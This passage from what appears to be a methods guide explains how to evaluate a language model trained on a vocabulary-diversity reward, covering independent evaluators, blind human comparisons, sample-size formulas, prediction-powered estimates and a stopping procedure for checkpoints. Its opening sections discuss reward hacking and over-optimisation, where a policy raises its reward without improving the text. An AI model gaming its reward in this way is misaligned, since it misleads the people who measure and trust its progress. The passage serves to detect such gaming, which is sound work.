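If the training score and the independent score both rise, the text has probably improved in some way that both measure, unless they share a bias. The team can check for a suspected bias, such as a preference for longer answers, by comparing texts that are alike in that feature, as Singhal and colleagues did with answers of similar length. The independent score will normally rise more slowly because of the regressional effect, so a widening gap between the two rising scores doesn't prove reward hacking.

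A flat curve from the independent evaluator is harder to interpret. Training may have raised the reward without improving the text, or the evaluator may have missed an improvement, for instance because its scores were already near the maximum. To find out, the team can ask an editor to improve some of the starting model's texts and then score both versions with the evaluator. If the edited texts score clearly higher, the flat curve is good evidence that training brought no similar improvement.

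If the reward rises while the independent score falls by more than chance would explain, over-optimisation is the likely cause. The checkpoint with the highest independent score suggests where training should have stopped, although chance partly determines which checkpoint that is. The independent score can keep falling after the reward has levelled off, because the policy may keep changing without gaining reward.

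A shift in domain can produce the same pattern without any loss of quality. Suppose a parser accepts 90% of good narrative sentences but only 70% of good dialogue. If training raises the share of dialogue from 10% to 60%, the parser's acceptance rate falls from 88% to 78%, even if every sentence is as good as before. A team can check for this by comparing scores before and after training separately for narrative and dialogue. It can also run the parser on human-written dialogue, which should score equally low if the parser is the cause. A shift in the other direction could hide a real decline, so the same checks are worth making when the independent score rises.

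### A blind comparison by human readers

Human readers' judgments are usually the best evidence of target quality, but researchers often don't collect them. In *Pearmut*, a paper on a tool for human evaluation, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 translation papers from the 2025 ACL conferences and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. Software that is hard to set up is becoming a weaker excuse for this omission. In their own small test, five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to get an example working with the tool.

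For a fair comparison, both models should answer the same randomly chosen prompts with the same sampling settings. A program should decide at random which answer appears on the left, and the raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. If the new model is compared only with the starting model, raters may prefer the new one because of something in its training other than the linguistic score. Comparing it with a control model, trained in the same way but without that score in the reward, shows what the score contributed.

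The layout of a rating task can also change the result. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each translation out of 100. The translations came from nine systems and a human translator, and raters saw between one and four at a time, in random order. Showing three at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between two raters from 20.0 to 17.0 points. But a translation scored slightly lower beside a stronger one, and the human translation ranked fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. A team should therefore choose the layout before it collects ratings.

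Zouhar and colleagues also included duplicate translations to check whether each rater was consistent, which helps explain low agreement between raters. A rater who gives opposite verdicts on the same pair may have found the two texts too similar to tell apart or the instructions unclear. If raters are consistent but disagree with one another, they probably have different tastes, and an average preference will describe few of them well.

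For a fixed number of judgements, more pairs are better than more raters per pair. If r raters each judge the same n pairs, and their verdicts on a pair correlate at ρ, the results are about as precise as

nr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. With 43 pairs, three raters and a correlation of 0.5, the 129 judgements are worth only about 65. A team still needs a second rater for some of the pairs, or it can't measure agreement at all.

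Raters should be able to call a tie, because forcing those with no preference to choose adds noise. Evaluators should then report wins, losses and ties separately, because the way ties are counted can change the result. For example, counting each tie as half a win would lower the preference for SAGA in Danish from 69% to 62%.

The team needs to plan for differences in length before comparing the models. It can give both models the same length limit in the prompt and report the average length of their outputs. It can also report the preference among pairs of similar length, or adjust for length with a regression like the one used for length-controlled win rates. It should still report the unadjusted result, since some of the extra length may be useful detail.

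### How many pairs a comparison needs

By convention, a test should have a 5% chance of finding a preference when there is none, and at least an 80% chance of finding one that exists. If readers really prefer the new model in a share p of non-tied pairs, the number of such pairs needed is about

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two error rates. For a preference of 60%, n = (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.01, or about 194. An exact test needs about 200, because the number of wins must be a whole number. If a third of all pairs end in ties, the team must collect about 300 pairs.

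| True preference (%) | Non-tied pairs needed | Chance of detecting it with 50 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 783 | 8 |
| 60 | 194 | 24 |
| 65 | 85 | 51 |
| 70 | 47 | 78 |
| 75 | 29 | 94 |
| 80 | 20 | 99 |

With 50 pairs, the new model must win at least 33, or 66%, for the result to be significant. If the true preference is 60%, a study of this size will miss it about three times in four and exaggerate it the rest of the time, since no significant result can be lower than 66%. SAGA's 80% preference in Icelandic, from 43 pairs, is large enough to be convincing. Its 60% preference in Norwegian, from 49 pairs, is weak evidence that readers preferred SAGA at all.

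### Combining many scores with a few human ratings

Two hundred human comparisons may be more than a team can afford. Prediction-powered evaluation tries to get more from fewer ratings by using an automatic score to reduce the uncertainty, while human ratings correct the score's bias. In the version used by Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, people rate L texts and an automatic evaluator scores these and U others. With Y for the human rating and F for the automatic score, the estimate of average quality is

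estimate = λ × (average of F over the U texts) + (average of Y − λF over the L texts)

where λ is the weight on the automatic score. If λ is 0, only the human ratings count. If λ is 1, the estimate is the average automatic score plus the average correction that people made to it.

Suppose an LLM judge gives 2,000 of the trained model's stories an average of 8.0 out of 10. Readers give another 100 of its stories an average of 6.4, while the judge gives the same 100 an average of 7.8, so it overrates them by 1.4 points. With λ = 1, the estimate is 8.0 + (6.4 − 7.8), or 6.6. This is slightly higher than the readers' own average because the judge scored their 100 stories 0.2 points lower than the other 2,000, which suggests that the readers happened to get a weaker sample.

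For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, even if the judge is badly biased. The best weight is

λ = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(F))

and it reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction r² × U/(L + U), where r is the correlation between human and automatic scores. If r is 0.6 in the story example, the saving is 34%, so 100 ratings are worth about 152.

### Why the ratings must come from the trained model

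A team that already has human ratings of the starting model's stories may overestimate the trained model if it reuses them to correct the judge's score. Suppose readers gave those stories an average of 6.3 and the judge gave them 6.7, which is 0.4 points too high. Subtracting 0.4 from the trained model's score of 8.0 gives 7.6, a full point above the estimate from the trained model's own stories.

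In the notation used earlier, the automatic score M is quality G plus a discrepancy ξ. Correcting the new model's score with the old model's ratings gives

(G_new + ξ_new) − ξ_old

Subtracting the old model's quality leaves ΔG + Δξ, which equals ΔM, the raw change in the score, so the correction has no effect. In the example, the team would report an improvement of 1.3 points, the same as the rise in the judge's score from 6.7 to 8.0, although the better estimate is 0.3. Because the judge scored 2,000 stories, the confidence interval could be narrow enough to make the reported figure look reliable. Ratings of an earlier checkpoint can mislead in the same way, because training changes the judge's errors at every stage.

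### How much annotation it saves

Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of human-rated translations from WMT. The 95% confidence intervals based only on an LLM grader's scores contained the true difference between systems about 30% of the time. Adding human ratings brought that figure close to 95%. The best metric for each set reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 9% to 19%, and BLEU reduced it by 0.3% to 4%. Metrics predicted the difference between two translations of a sentence less well than they predicted the quality of either one.

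Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how a judge can reduce the number of human ratings needed. If the judge explains 70% of the variance in human ratings (an R² of 0.70) and scores 2,000 texts, 65 human ratings can give the same precision as 200 without the judge. Scoring more texts with the judge would help little, because the number of human ratings can't fall below 200 × (1 − R²), or 60. But an R² of 0.70 is optimistic for comparing systems. With 0.186, the highest value that Gao, Sicilia and Shi found, Kim's formula requires about 166 human ratings.

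Chatbot comparisons probably offer a similar saving. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences. If people and the judge each choose either side about equally often, the correlation between their choices is 0.37, so the saving is probably at most 13%, the square of that correlation. Optimisation may reduce the saving further. In the earlier example with independent errors, selection weakened the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.30, which would cut the possible saving from 50% to 9%. The team should therefore estimate R² from the trained model's texts too.

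*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends a simpler method that gets much of the benefit. Evaluators sort the texts into groups by automatic score, draw a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, average the human ratings within each group, and weight those averages by group size. With ten groups, adding the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27% in the paper's main tests. Only human ratings are averaged, so a biased judge makes the sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate.

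Fixing the sampling plan in advance also protects the confidence interval. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used early ratings to decide which texts to rate next, then pooled all the ratings, their nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes earlier preferences don't influence which items people judge, and offers a method for cases where they do.

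Very small samples also need a different test. In simulations by Gao, Sicilia and Shi with 20 human ratings, the usual test based on the normal distribution found a nonexistent difference up to 12.3% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly swapping the two systems' labels, stayed close to 5%.

### A procedure for training on a linguistic score

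The story-writing team could put these precautions together as follows.

1. Before training, the team measures MATTR in human stories of the same kind and length. If the starting model already scores higher than they do, the team chooses another reward.

2. It sets aside separate prompts for training, for monitoring and for the final test. It also chooses one evaluator to monitor training and another that nobody will run until the end. Neither should share the reward's data or its obvious weaknesses.

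3. It writes down the sampling temperature, the length limit, the number of checkpoints, the treatment of ties and the statistical test. If a 60% preference would be worth having, it plans for about 200 non-tied pairs. It also trains a control model without MATTR in the reward.

4. At each checkpoint, it runs the monitoring evaluator and reads some randomly chosen stories. It stops when the monitoring score has been more than two standard errors below its best value at two checkpoints in a row, or when readers find a new fault that is spreading. It then keeps the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the best. (These thresholds are reasonable conventions, and a team could choose others, provided it does so beforehand.)

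5. It runs the final evaluator once and has people compare the chosen checkpoint's stories with the control's. If the results are disappointing and the team resumes training, it has now used that evaluator to make a choice. The next final test needs a different evaluator or new human ratings.

6. It reports the rise in MATTR as evidence that training changed the vocabulary. Beside it, the team gives the scores of the control model and the human stories, average lengths, the final evaluator's result, and the number of checkpoints and settings it tried. It also reports tests of other abilities, such as reading comprehension. For the human comparison, it gives the agreement between raters and the full count. With 118 wins, 82 losses and 90 ties, for example, the preference is 59% without ties, with a 95% interval from 52% to 66%. A random sample of stories lets readers of the report judge the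 prose for themselves.
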